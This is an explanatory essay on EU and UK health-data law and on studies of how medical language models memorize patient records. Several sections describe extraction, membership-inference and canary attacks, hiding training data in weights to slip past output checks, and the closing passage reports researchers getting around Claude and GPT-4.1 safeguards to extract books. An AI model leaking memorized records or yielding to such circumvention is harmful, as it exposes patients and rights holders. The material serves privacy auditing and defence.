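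The ruling is also relevant to the weights, because the court accepted that data which is anonymous for its holder can become personal when made available to someone who can identify the person. The company may not know who Ruth is, but her former colleague can identify her if its chatbot gives him the line about the overdose. A developer that offers a model to the public therefore has to consider what all of its users might know, which is close to the EDPB's test.

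The EDPB included the ruling in its July 2026 draft guidelines on anonymisation. According to Sidley Austin, the final guidelines will replace a 2014 opinion that regulators still had to consult when applying Opinion 28/2024. The public consultation ran until 30 October 2026, so the wording may still change. The consultation on the research guidelines closed in June. IDPC's *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026) reports that the EDPB also adopted guidelines on web scraping for generative AI at its July meeting.

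### The proposal to change the GDPR

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. Another part of the package, which postponed deadlines in the EU's AI Act, became law in July 2026, but the changes to the GDPR have not been adopted.

The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. The two sides can negotiate a final text only after that. On 27 November, Science Europe, an association of research organisations, was still asking for changes ahead of those talks in its *Position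 Statement Digital Omnibus*.

The Commission wants to define scientific research in the GDPR for the first time. The proposed definition, quoted in Wyber's *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (2026), includes technological development and allows research to "aim to further a commercial interest". Research would also have to aim to increase society's knowledge and wellbeing and follow the ethical standards of its field. William Fry's *Insights from the EU Digital Omnibus Package* explains that reuse for research would automatically count as compatible with the original purpose. A February draft from the Council of the EU added that organisations should not need to consider the factors in Article 6(4), but the October text has replaced that draft.

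Under this definition, the company would have a better argument that pretraining its chatbot is research. Some members of Parliament want to state that developing and testing AI can be research, while others want to exclude it. The two members in charge of the file have proposed opposing definitions, one based on the OECD's description of research and development and the other limited to independent work in the public interest. According to Stevens & Bolton, the EDPB and the EDPS support having a definition but want it to be more precise and require a systematic method and independence.

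This may matter more to patients than the parts of the proposal that mention AI. If reuse for research is always compatible with the original purpose, how widely their data can be reused depends on how research is defined.

Under the member states' text, developers may rely on legitimate interests to process personal data when they develop or run AI. The campaign group noyb argues in *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation" for AI companies* (2026) that this would make nearly any use "in the context of AI" automatically lawful. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), however, developers would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, who would keep their right to object. noyb replies that mentioning these rights adds nothing because they already exist. noyb is partly right, but existing safeguards still apply. noyb also says that Germany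 supported the text, which is wrong.

The text is considerably narrower for health data than noyb's headline suggests. KIberblick reports that the training set could contain health data only if developers collected it incidentally. Developers who found such data would have to delete it or, if deletion was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

The proposal would help a developer whose web dataset happened to include Lapine's photos, but not the company with Ruth's notes, because that company asked for them. At present, the ruling in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* puts the developer in serious legal difficulty. Under the proposal, it could keep a model trained on the photos if it could not remove them and made sure they were never disclosed. That would protect Lapine against disclosure, but her pictures would remain "part of a product", which was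 her complaint.

The Commission also wanted to narrow the GDPR's definition of personal data. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states rejected this after the EDPB and the EDPS objected. But KIberblick notes that part of the idea returns in a new article on coded data. Such data would not be personal for a third party who could not identify the people in it, but would become personal again if that party passed it to someone who could. Contractors who process data on another organisation's behalf would always remain under the GDPR.

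This is close to what the court said in *EDPS v SRB*, so it may change less than either side suggests. It would still give companies that buy coded medical records a clear provision to cite. They may find it more useful than the article on AI training, because it could take their copy of the data outside the GDPR.

### What the UK changed in 2025

Ruth's real hospital is in England, where a separate version of the GDPR applies. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended it in ways that resemble parts of the EU proposal. Scientific research now means any research that can reasonably be described as scientific, whether commercial or not. The Act also moved the provision allowing consent to an area of research from the preamble into the law itself. Researchers can ask for such consent if they cannot fully identify their purposes at the time, the request meets recognised ethical standards, and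 they let people agree to only part of the research where possible.

The Act writes into law the ICO's distinction between two kinds of data when deciding on compatible reuse. An organisation that collected data on the basis of consent must normally ask for consent again before reusing it, but it can reuse other data for research if the safeguards are in place.

The Act would make it easier for the British company that wanted Ruth's notes for a chatbot to call its work research. The company would still need to meet a condition for using health data, and the condition for research requires the work to be in the public interest. The hospital would also still owe Ruth a duty of confidentiality.

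## The European Health Data Space: permits in place of consent

Under the GDPR, Ruth's European hospital can refuse the company that wants her notes. From 26 March 2029, the hospital may have to hand them over without her consent if a public authority has given the company a permit. *Regulation (EU) 2025/327 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) creates this permit system as part of the European Health Data Space (EHDS). The duty to supply data covers hospitals, research organisations and companies that make health products or wellness apps. A psychiatrist who works alone would normally be exempt. Because EU law requires the hospital to share the data, the GDPR's compatibility test should matter much less.

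### Purposes, prohibitions and the opt-out

The Regulation lists six purposes for secondary use. Only public bodies may use data for the first three, public health, policymaking and official statistics. Companies can also apply to use data for education, health research and improving care. Research includes "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms", including in medical devices and AI systems. The research must contribute to public health or to the quality and safety of care, and aim to benefit people such as patients and health professionals.

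Nobody may use data obtained through a permit for:

- decisions that harm a person or group, based on their health data;
- decisions about job offers, or worse terms for insurance, credit and other services;
- advertising or marketing;
- developing harmful products, such as tobacco, weapons or products designed to be addictive;
- activities that conflict with ethical rules in national law.

A country cannot use the last item to reintroduce a consent requirement. The preamble excludes national ethical rules about consent and bars member states from requiring consent for secondary use under this system. They may add stricter safeguards for some data, including genetic data and biobanks. Irish researchers, who now generally need explicit consent, would therefore not need it for ordinary hospital records obtained with an EHDS permit.

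Ruth can instead opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can change her mind later. National law may override her choice for public health work or important research, but only for public bodies and organisations working for them, and only if they cannot get the data another way in time.

*D8.1 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on implementing opt-out* (Misek, Bencze and colleagues, 2026) is non-binding advice from TEHDAS2, an EU-funded project that helps countries prepare for the EHDS. Misek and colleagues stress that the law permits the use, and that the opt-out is a safeguard against it rather than a form of presumed consent. This is at least candid, since it doesn't treat Ruth's silence as agreement. They also point out that the right applies only within the EHDS, so a hospital could still share her data under other laws after she had opted out.

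### Preparations in late 2026

Nobody has yet applied for a permit, because the rules on secondary use do not apply until March 2029. Genetic data, clinical trial data and some other categories follow in March 2031. Member states have until March 2027 to name the health data access bodies that will issue permits. The European Commission must also set the application forms and the technical requirements for secure processing environments by then.

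Taylor Wessing's *EHDS implementation* reports that in April 2026 the Commission set the working rules for the board that will coordinate the system. Germany's national contact point will be an office at the federal medicines agency, according to heise online's *European Health Data Space enters into force*. TEHDAS2 has published specifications for secure environments and scheduled its final conference for 16 November 2026, according to EP PerMed, a European partnership for personalised medicine.

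### One application, from request to model

Suppose the company drops its chatbot and proposes a clinical foundation model instead. The model would resemble Comet but also learn from free text. The company wants the records of two million patients at hospitals in two EU countries.

The company files one application, which goes to the access bodies in both countries. It must name the people who would see the data, explain the intended use and the expected benefit, and show why anonymised data would not be enough. The access bodies publish the application. They then check that the purpose is on the list, that the data is necessary and proportionate, and that the company has suitable expertise and safeguards.

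The check on purpose looks easy to pass, because training an algorithm is on the list and the applicant does not have to name a disease. Proportionality should be harder to show, because the company must explain why it needs two million whole records. It could answer that models like Comet predict better as the training data grows. That is true, but the argument sets no obvious limit, and an access body that accepts it may struggle to refuse a request for twenty million.

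The original chatbot would be a weaker candidate, since most of what it does is unrelated to health. The company could still cite the Regulation's preamble, which counts the training of algorithms "that could be used in healthcare" as research.

The access bodies have three months to decide and can take three more. The hospitals then have up to three months to supply the records, and an access body can extend this by three. The access bodies normally have another two months to make the data available. The company could therefore wait eight months, or 14 with both extensions. During that time someone replaces the patients' names with codes and removes the records of patients who opted out before the permit was issued.

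The company trains its model inside the secure environment. Only the people named in the permit can enter, and the system logs what they do. A permit lasts up to ten years, and the access body can extend it once by up to ten more. When the model is finished, the company asks to take the weights out.

### Can the weights leave as an anonymous result?

Access bodies must review download requests so that users take out only "non-personal electronic health data". The company must also publish its results within 18 months of finishing, and those results "shall contain only anonymous data". Neither provision mentions trained models.

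The sensible approach is to check whether the weights contain personal data, using the EDPB's test that the chance of extracting it must be insignificant for every patient. The company could argue that weights are software, not health data, and so need no review, but this would defeat the rule, because a user could then take out a model that reproduces patients' notes word for word. The university could probably meet the test with a small relapse model that uses twenty facts about each patient. The company would find it much harder, because it would have to show that no prompt is likely to produce a passage like the one about Ruth's overdose for any of two million people.

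A defender of the company could reply that lawmakers plainly expected some models to be exported. They listed AI training as a permitted purpose and require access bodies to report how many AI applications people have developed with the data. A model has little use as a product if nobody can export it. This is a good argument against a blanket ban on exporting models, but it does not justify exporting a model that fails the test.

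Official guidance may not settle the question soon. Whether weights contain personal data depends on how the GDPR is interpreted. According to TMF's *Be prepared for public consultations in TEHDAS2* (2026), a draft guideline on research outcomes covers both provisions but leaves GDPR interpretation outside its scope.

The company has good reason to be careful, because taking personal health data out of a secure environment can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If someone later extracted a patient's record from the exported model, an access body could argue that the company had taken personal health data out when it exported the model.

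Keeping the weights inside the environment is safer but limits their use. Only people named in the permit can enter, so doctors could not simply start consulting the model. The access body must also delete the health data in the environment within six months of the permit's expiry, and this presumably covers the weights if they contain personal data. The deadline does not apply to a model that passes the test.

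### How output checkers test a model

British secure data environments have more experience with this problem. Their staff normally check tables and charts for problems such as a cell that describes only two or three people, but they cannot check a file of model weights in the same way. In 2022 GRAIMATTER, a project led by the University of Dundee, published recommendations for checking trained models before release. SACRO, a successor led by the University of the West of England in 2023, developed software to help staff check both models and ordinary statistics.

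A checker first looks at the type of model, because some types store training records and exporting the model would export those records too. K-nearest neighbours, a common method, predicts by finding the most similar past patients, so the saved file contains past patients' records. Some support vector machines, another common type, also store training records.

The software next compares the settings with recommended limits, warns the researcher and writes a report for the checker. One such setting is the minimum group size in a decision tree, which divides patients into smaller and smaller groups according to their characteristics. If the researcher allows groups of one, a branch of the tree may describe Ruth alone.

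The software then attacks the model. In a membership inference test, it runs the model on the records of patients in the training set and of others the researcher held back. If the model is noticeably more confident about the first group, an outsider could use the difference to tell who was in the training set. A score of 0.5 means the attack does no better than guessing, and 1 means it is always right. Another test measures whether someone who knows most of a patient's record can infer the missing part more accurately if the patient was in the training set.

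A person makes the final decision. The checker can release the model, ask the researcher to retrain it with safer settings, or refuse.

These checks are valuable, but an average score close to 0.5 can hide a few patients whom the attack identifies almost every time. If there were one such patient in every 10,000, the company's model would expose 200 people. Patients with unusual histories are the most likely to be exposed.

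The tools also work best on fairly small models that classify patients. Some of the strongest membership tests require training dozens of comparison models, which is feasible for a decision tree but takes too much computation for a large foundation model. A model trained on free text can also reproduce part of a patient's notes, which a decision tree cannot do.

A dishonest researcher could hide training data in a model's weights. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) showed that this is possible with little loss of accuracy. A standard attack might not find the hidden data, so the environment's logs and code checks matter more here.

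A good score on any such test covers only known attacks, and nobody can recall weights once others have copied them.

### The case for permits

The main argument against relying on consent is that the people who give it often differ from those who do not. Tu, Willison, Silver and colleagues documented this in *Impracticability of Informed Consent in the Registry of the Canadian Stroke Network* (2004). When nurses asked stroke patients for consent to join a registry, 39% of eligible patients enrolled in the first phase and 51% in the second. About 7% of enrolled patients died in hospital, compared with about 22% of the others. Many of the sickest patients were missing, so a model trained on the registry would have greatly underestimated how deadly strokes were.

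Opt-outs can also bias a dataset, as Misek and colleagues acknowledge, but probably less if few patients use them. A model meant to serve everyone especially needs complete data. Asking two million people again about each new use would be very expensive, and many would have moved, died or stopped replying.

A permit system also provides safeguards that consent cannot. Somebody with relevant expertise reads the application and can refuse it, inspect the work and impose fines. In the United States, a hospital can give a company de-identified transcripts without any public body reviewing the plan. The EU's ban on using the data for insurance and employment decisions also protects groups from harm that Ruth could not prevent by refusing consent for herself.

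### The case against

Ruth can no longer choose between projects. She might gladly help the university study relapse but not want to help the company, and a single opt-out makes her accept both or refuse both. Countries may offer finer choices but do not have to. Nobody has to write to her about a permit, so she would need to search a public register to find out about it. According to Misek and colleagues, patients who have opted out will not be able to see which projects left out their data.

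She also told her psychiatrist in confidence about the overdose. If patients learn that companies can obtain notes like hers without asking them, some may tell their doctors less. The number is hard to predict, but psychiatric patients seem the most likely to do so.

The more serious weakness is that the rules may not control how a model is used after its release. The permit binds the company's use of the data, and the list of prohibited uses covers health data obtained through a permit, but the list does not clearly cover a model trained on that data. An insurer that bought the finished model, as in Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's example, would run it on applicants' own data, which never came through a permit. A company that planned the sale from the start would probably break the rules, but one that received the offer two years later might not.

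The Regulation lets access bodies attach specific conditions to a permit, which could include limits on the finished model, but no access body has to impose such limits. TEHDAS2 recommends that countries monitor for misuse after they have issued permits.

Patients give up individual consent in exchange for public control. That seems fair while the data and the model stay in the secure environment. The exchange is much less convincing when a company takes a general-purpose model out, because most of the control applies only inside that environment.

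### What the public accepts

People who have time to consider the question tend to support using patient records for research, with an opt-out. Tully, Bozentko, Clement and colleagues (2018) ran two citizens' juries in Manchester for *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records for Research*. Of the 34 jurors, 33 supported this use. Of those, 24 wanted an opt-out, six wanted researchers to ask first and three wanted no consent process. Over the three days, 17 jurors became more willing to share data for public benefit and two moved towards more patient control.

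That is close to the EHDS model, but 34 people in one English city are a small sample, and most Europeans will never spend three days considering the subject. In *Patient Views on Research Use of Clinical Data without Consent* (2019), Richter and colleagues found similar support among 503 outpatients surveyed at a hospital in northern Germany. More than nine in ten would give broad consent, and about three quarters would also accept research without consent.

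Support falls when companies are involved. Ipsos MORI surveyed about 2,000 British adults for the Wellcome Trust's *The One-Way Mirror* (2016). Just over half supported giving commercial organisations access to health data for research, about a quarter opposed it, and 17% ruled out access by private companies under any circumstances. In the accompanying workshops, many people opposed uses for insurance and marketing, which the EHDS also prohibits.

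Behaviour can change much faster than these figures suggest. In June 2021, more than a million people in England registered an opt-out during a dispute over a plan to collect GP records centrally. The government then put the plan on hold.

None of these surveys asked about a general-purpose model that leaves the secure environment and has no fixed use, so support for "research" is fairly weak evidence of support for such a model.

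### If a patient opts out after the permit

Suppose the access body issues the company's permit in May 2030 and Ruth opts out in June, before her hospital has sent any records. The company still gets her notes, because under the Regulation an opt-out applies only to permits that an access body approves afterwards. The company could train one model on her notes in 2031 and another in 2038. If the access body then extended the permit for ten more years, it is unclear whether her opt-out would then apply.

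Misek and colleagues defend the rule on the grounds that if patients could leave a dataset halfway through a study, nobody could repeat the analysis and check the result. That is a good reason to preserve the data behind a finished study, but a much weaker one for letting the company train new models on Ruth's notes eight years after she objected.

The opt-out does not require the company to change or withdraw a model it has already trained. Ruth could try the GDPR's separate right to object, but she would need to give reasons relating to her own situation, and the company could argue that its grounds outweigh hers. If the weights are anonymous, she has no right to object to their use.

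## What medical models memorize

Whether a model's weights count as anonymous under the EDPB's test depends on how likely someone is to extract a patient's data from them. Researchers have begun to measure this for models trained on patient records, and their results range from recovering thousands of names and dates to recovering almost nothing. They tested very different models, and some researchers assumed an attacker who started with far more information.

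### Memorization and three kinds of attack

A model has memorized a passage of Ruth's notes if its weights hold information specific to that passage, beyond what it learned about psychiatric notes in general. Extraction means getting the model to output the passage. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) treats memorization as a fact about the model and extraction as a fact about its outputs. A model may hold text that nobody can realistically get it to produce.

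To extract text from a model, an attacker normally needs something to prompt it with. In many experiments, this is the true opening of the passage, which the model then has to continue. Ruth's former colleague knows about the fire at the bakery but has never seen her notes, and is therefore a much weaker attacker.

Membership inference reveals only whether a person's data was in the training set, and the attacker must already hold the person's record or a good part of it. Learning that Ruth's data was in the set would reveal her depression if everyone in the set had depression, but almost nothing if the set covered nearly everyone in England.

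In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a patient's record and tries to infer a missing item, such as a diagnosis. The colleague might enter Ruth's age, drugs and recent appointments to see whether the model predicts an overdose. These results are the hardest to interpret, because a good medical model should also predict accurately for patients outside its training data.

### When a match is evidence of memory

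Clinical notes are full of stock phrases, so a model can often continue one correctly without having memorized it. Researchers therefore look for long matches. According to Cooper, the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 English words.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how much short matches can overstate memorization. They used OLMo 2, a language model whose training data is public, and took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 from articles dated after the training data ended. When the model had to supply the next ten tokens, it got 7.54% of the training passages exactly right. It also got about 1.84% of the newer passages right, though it could not have memorized them. So roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization was text the model could predict without having memorized it. With 50 tokens, the rates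 were 0.74% for the training passages and 0.04% for the newer ones.

The same kind of comparison can reveal memorized text that extraction misses. Cooper and colleagues tested a large version of Llama 3.1 on *The Da Vinci Code*. The model gave passages covering 68.5% of the book a higher probability than any passage original to a newer book by the same author. Only 12.3% of the book would appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. A failed extraction is therefore weak evidence that a model has not memorized a text, although memorized text poses little threat if it would take longer than the age of the universe to appear.

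Researchers can also plant the evidence themselves. A canary is a random marker that they add to the training data. Nobody could guess it from the surrounding text, so if the trained model favours it, the reason must be that the model memorized it. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced a score for this in 2019, called exposure:

exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ (rank)

Here |R| is the number of markers the researchers could have chosen, and the rank is the planted marker's position when they sort all the candidates from most to least likely according to the model.

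Suppose researchers add a random nine-digit number to one patient's record. There are a billion possible numbers, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9. If the model rates the planted number as the most likely, its rank is 1. Since log₂ of 1 is 0, the exposure is 29.9 − 0, or 29.9 bits. A rank of 1,000 would give an exposure of about 19.9 bits. If the model had memorized nothing, the number would typically rank near the middle of the list, for an exposure of about 1 bit.

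A high exposure does not mean the model will produce the number when asked for it. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted email addresses and phone numbers in training data. They found that strong scores on such measures did not reliably identify the ones they could later extract.

### The Yale study of medical text

*Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested language models adapted to medicine. The Yale-led study appeared in *Nature Communications* in June 2026.

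Li and colleagues first tested models that other groups had made by further pretraining a finished general model on medical text. They gave each model the first 50 to 500 tokens of a training text and had it write 500 more, always choosing the most likely next token. They counted a text as memorized if the output shared an unbroken run of at least 30 tokens with the real continuation, and also reported results for runs of 50.

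One of the models, Me-LLaMA, had been trained on notes from MIMIC-III, a widely used collection of de-identified hospital records. When given the first 50 tokens of each text, it reproduced a 30-token run from 15.32% of the texts, compared with 0.10% for Llama 2, the general model it was built from. For 50-token runs, the rates were 5.41% and 0.02%.

Chance cannot explain a gap that large. But the comparison with Llama 2 favors a large gap. Llama 2 had probably been trained on few hospital notes, so it had little chance to learn their stock phrases, and the version tested had 7 billion weights against Me-LLaMA's 13 billion. Notes from the same hospital that the developers had kept out of training would have been a fairer test. Some of the 15% is probably boilerplate. Li and colleagues read 400 of the matches that another model, Meditron, produced from a collection of clinical guidelines,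 and 192 were the same disclaimer from a medical website.

The study's best-known finding, that up to 87% of memorized content survives later fine-tuning, comes from clinical guidelines, not patient records. Li and colleagues compared the 50-token passages that Meditron reproduced before and after it was fine-tuned to answer medical exam questions. With 500-token prompts from the guidelines, 87% of the passages that either version reproduced were reproduced by both. With 50-token prompts the figure was 72%, and for abstracts of medical papers it ranged from 50% to 76%. Memorized patient notes seem likely to survive too, since little in fine-tuning for a new task would remove them, but the experiment did not test this.

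The second part dealt with models fine-tuned on medical exam questions, and the third with models fine-tuned on hospital records. For the third, Li and colleagues fine-tuned two models with 8 billion weights each to help doctors with diagnosis. They used the records of 10,000 people admitted to hospital from a Yale emergency department. Each record described the current illness and included test results and a list of diagnoses. After fine-tuning, the first diagnosis suggested by one model, based on Llama 3, was right 54.8% of the time, up from 48.6%.

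With 50-token prompts, the other model, Med-Llama-3, reproduced 30-token runs from none of the records before fine-tuning and from 4.63% afterwards. With 500-token prompts, the rate rose from 8.82% to 30.52%. The model matched nearly 9% of the records before it had trained on them, presumably because clinical language is repetitive and a long prompt makes much of it predictable. For 50-token runs, the rate rose from 2.41% to 5.59%.

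In its 10,000 responses, the model based on Llama 3 also reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information, the identifying details that US privacy law covers: 2,212 dates and ages, 901 names and 79 locations. A program flagged them and the researchers checked each against the patient's notes. Many of the names may be doctors' names, since the study's example is a signature on a scan report, and the model may have copied some of the ages from the prompt. Li and colleagues deliberately left the identifiers in the records, so the count does not apply to a model trained on de-identified notes.

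The researchers' manual review is more relevant to de-identified data. They read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the originals and found 98 sensitive details outside the standard definition of protected information, including 19 references to alcohol or other substance use and two to family trauma. Removing Ruth's name would not remove the fire or the overdose. The researchers also counted 30 identifiers that the program had missed, but 23 of these were the patient's gender, which is not on HIPAA's list of identifiers.

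Stopping training early limited memorization in this study but did not prevent it. The rate of memorization was already rising by the third or fourth pass through the records, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh. Stopping at the seventh avoided a further rise in memorization, from 7.53% to 11.61% by the tenth. A hospital that stopped at the third would have protected its patients somewhat better but had a less accurate tool.

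Li and colleagues did not look for the strongest possible attack, so a determined attacker might recover more.

### What someone with an appointment reminder could learn

To use the Yale prompts, an attacker would already need the start of a patient's notes, which few people outside the hospital would have. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, asked what people with less information could recover. They took a language model with 9 billion weights and continued its pretraining on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients of small American family practices. They left names in the notes, and every patient had at least one sensitive diagnosis.

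The model recovered sensitive diagnoses no better than chance when given public facts such as a patient's age, occupation and number of children. The researchers then gave it the patient's name and date of birth, the date of the latest visit, the clinician's name and the location of the practice. Nearly 96% of the notes it generated from these details contained text copied from the patient's real notes, on average from almost three different ones.

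The generated notes also revealed diagnoses, with an AUROC of 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. AUROC is the chance that a test scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Medical inference is an unlikely explanation, because a name and an appointment date give a doctor hardly any reason to suspect HIV. To check, Ronaghi and colleagues also ran the test on patients outside the training set, matched by age, sex and number of notes.

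They found that 36% of the copied tokens were template text, such as section headings and lists of symptoms the patient did not have. Studies that count every match therefore overstate the harm. Even so, this is the most worrying result for patients, because the attacker needs so few details. A receptionist or billing clerk could have them, and so could a partner from whom the patient had kept an abortion secret.

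The prompt probably worked so well because each training note began with the same details. Removing names and dates before training would have stopped an attacker from using them this way, but Ruth's colleague could still prompt the model with the bakery fire.

### Six tests on coded histories

Models such as Comet and Foresight train on codes instead of sentences. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, designed six tests for such models and tried them on EHRMamba2, which had trained on coded records from MIMIC-IV, a later version of the MIMIC collection. The tests measure:

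- how closely the histories that the model generates resemble those of real training patients;
- how often it predicts a sensitive diagnosis that the researchers have left out of the prompt;
- whether a second program can read sensitive diagnoses from embeddings, the lists of numbers with which the model summarises a patient;
- whether membership inference works;
- whether a prediction changes when the researchers alter personal details such as the patient's age;
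- whether small groups, such as patients with a rare diagnosis, are more exposed than others.

In the first test, the generated histories matched the real ones more closely when the prompt contained more of the patient's codes. The closest matches were harmless, consisting mostly of routine blood tests with normal results.

The second test covered infectious diseases, substance abuse and mental illness. The model's AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.62 when it was given only a patient's age, and between 0.72 and 0.75 when it was given the first 50 codes of the patient's history. The researchers flagged a patient if more than 30% of the generated futures included the diagnosis. They flagged nobody using age alone. Using 50 codes, they flagged 202 patients for mental illness, and 72% of them had such a diagnosis. The test missed nearly nine in ten of the patients with a mental illness diagnosis.

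Membership inference separated training patients from others only slightly, and the difference was not statistically significant, although the attacker had up to 1,024 tokens of each patient's history. The program that read the embeddings did no better than chance. That is odd, because the model's own continuations were well above chance when it had the same number of codes. The program may have been too weak to find information that was there.

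### Memory or medical inference

The rise in AUROC from 0.6 to 0.75 could mean that the model leaks more memorized data when the attacker knows more about a patient. It could equally reflect inferences that a competent doctor would make from the same information. Tonekaboni and colleagues give the example of a patient with a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell. The model predicted HIV in over 30% of its continuations. Low counts are common in people with HIV, so the prediction is reasonable even if the model memorized nothing about this patient.

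The researchers' example of a more suspicious prediction involves a 48-year-old who came to an emergency department with a history of falls and went home soon afterwards. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its continuations, and the researchers saw nothing in the prompt to justify this. But a doctor might well ask a middle-aged patient with repeated falls about drinking.

The fifth test is meant to settle such cases by changing the patient's age. If the prediction disappears after a small change, Tonekaboni and colleagues take that as a sign that the model memorized the individual. This is useful when the age changes from 48 to 49, but much less informative over a wider range, because many diagnoses become more or less common with age and the model should have learned that. The test of small groups had a similar problem. Two rare codes led to high predictions of a sensitive condition,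 but one was for dependence on sedatives and the other for a manic episode, so the answer was already in the prompt.

A better method is to run the same attack on patients whose records the developers kept out of training. The model can only use medical inference for those patients. If the attack works just as well on them, it has revealed no memory of the training patients, however accurate it is.

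### Held-out patients and random labels

Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues built their 2026 study, *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, around that comparison. They trained a model with 49.5 million weights on the coded histories of 228,508 patients in MIMIC-IV and left tens of thousands of other patients out of the training data.

In one test, the model had to reproduce 100 consecutive tokens from the middle of a patient's history. It did better when given more of the preceding history, both for patients in the training data and for patients outside it. The largest advantage for training patients was 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points.

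In another test, the researchers chose 300 training patients and 300 held-out patients, all diagnosed with depression. They gave the model just enough of each patient's history to match no other patient in the training set, then generated 20 possible futures for each patient. In the version of the model that predicted best, depression appeared in 16.4% of the futures for training patients and 16.8% for held-out patients. There was no sign that training on a patient's record made the model more likely to generate the diagnosis.

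The researchers repeated this with patients who did not have depression. The model predicted depression in 11.0% of futures for patients in the training set and 12.0% for patients outside it. It therefore predicted depression more often for people who had it, including people whose records it had never processed. This is medical inference, and an attacker could use it against any patient, whether or not her hospital had shared her data.

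The result is reassuring but narrow. The prompts were deliberately short, and the model stopped after 1,000 tokens, but about a third of the patients with depression had no depression diagnosis in the first 1,000 tokens of their records. A longer prompt or a different diagnosis might produce a different result.

For the third test, Stibbe and colleagues trained a second model with canaries, which were random labels, A or B, added to the end of each patient's record. Because the labels were random, medical knowledge could not help the model predict them. With only two possible labels, exposure could never exceed one bit, so they used AUROC to measure how well the model distinguished patients labeled A from those labeled B. The AUROC was 0.500 for held-out patients, as expected by chance, and 0.549 for training patients (95% confidence interval 0.547 to 0.551).

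The model had therefore memorized something, but very little about any individual patient. Even when prompted with the patient's preceding history, it gave the correct label a probability above 75% for only one of the 228,508 training patients, and it gave the wrong label a probability that high for one other. This partly answers the objection that an average can hide a few badly exposed patients, but only for random labels. A model might memorize an unusual illness more strongly than a random label.

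To check whether the test had found little memorization only because it was insensitive, the researchers deliberately overtrained a model on 1,000 patients. The AUROC for the labels rose to 1.000, so the method can detect strong memorization.

### Why the results differ

The most obvious difference is that some models were trained on sentences and others on codes. A psychiatrist can describe Ruth's illness in words that nobody has used before, and a model that repeats 50 tokens of that description has exposed her. Stibbe and colleagues' model had a vocabulary of 4,509 tokens and, like Comet, reduced each blood test result to one of ten groups. When a model reproduces a run of such tokens correctly, the run is often just a normal set of results. None of these studies trained comparable models on the notes and the codes of the same patients, so nobody can say how much of the gap this difference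 explains.

The models also differed enormously in size relative to their training data. The models that Li and colleagues fine-tuned had about 800,000 weights for each patient record, although fine-tuning adjusted only a small set of added weights. Ronaghi and colleagues' model had over 300,000 per patient, and Stibbe and colleagues' model had about 217. Comet and Foresight, the two largest projects, have fewer than ten and about four, respectively. On this measure, they look safer than any model in these experiments, but none of the studies tested either of them.

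Larger models also seem to memorize more of the same text. The 70-billion-weight version of Meditron reproduced 30-token runs from 21.78% of the clinical guidelines, compared with 10.48% for the 7-billion-weight version. Stibbe and colleagues tested only one size, and say they would like to vary size, data and training time systematically.

The effect of repetition varied by model. Noor and colleagues planted contact details between one and 50 times in a set of fine-tuning data and tested four models. Two of them reproduced at least half of the details planted ten times when given the preceding text. A third did not reach that level until 50 copies. The fourth, which its developers had pretrained with differential privacy to limit memorization, never reached it.

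The coded model memorized much less than the Yale models, even though its training settings imply that the best version had gone through all of its data roughly 500 times, compared with about seven for the Yale models. Going through a large and varied dataset many times evidently does not have the same effect as repeating one patient's details within it, at least in a small model.

That kind of repetition is common in medicine because clinicians copy text from one note to the next. Developers can delete exact duplicates, but the copies often differ by a few words. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) found that a near-copy can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact copy, and that standard methods of removing duplicates leave such text in place. If each of Ruth's psychiatrists pasted in the paragraph about the overdose,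 it may be the part of her record that a model retains best. Patients with long illnesses are probably more exposed than those who saw a doctor once.

These results suggest that a narrow purpose does not by itself protect patients. The Yale team trained its models for one medical task that would have been easy to describe on a consent form, yet the models reproduced thousands of identifying details. In Stibbe and colleagues' tests, a model that uses codes and can forecast almost anything disclosed very little. A hospital that fine-tunes a large language model on a few thousand of its own notes should worry more about disclosure than a national project that uses codes, even though patients would find the hospital's purpose much easier to understand.

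### Large commercial models

The companies behind the best-known chatbots do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot easily compare patients whose records are in it with patients whose records are not. The strongest evidence of memorization in these models involves text from books.

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. The researchers recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3. GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter, or 4.0% of the book. The researchers had to get around the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but not those of Gemini and Grok. These were the best results for one very famous book, and most attempts on other books recovered 10% or less.

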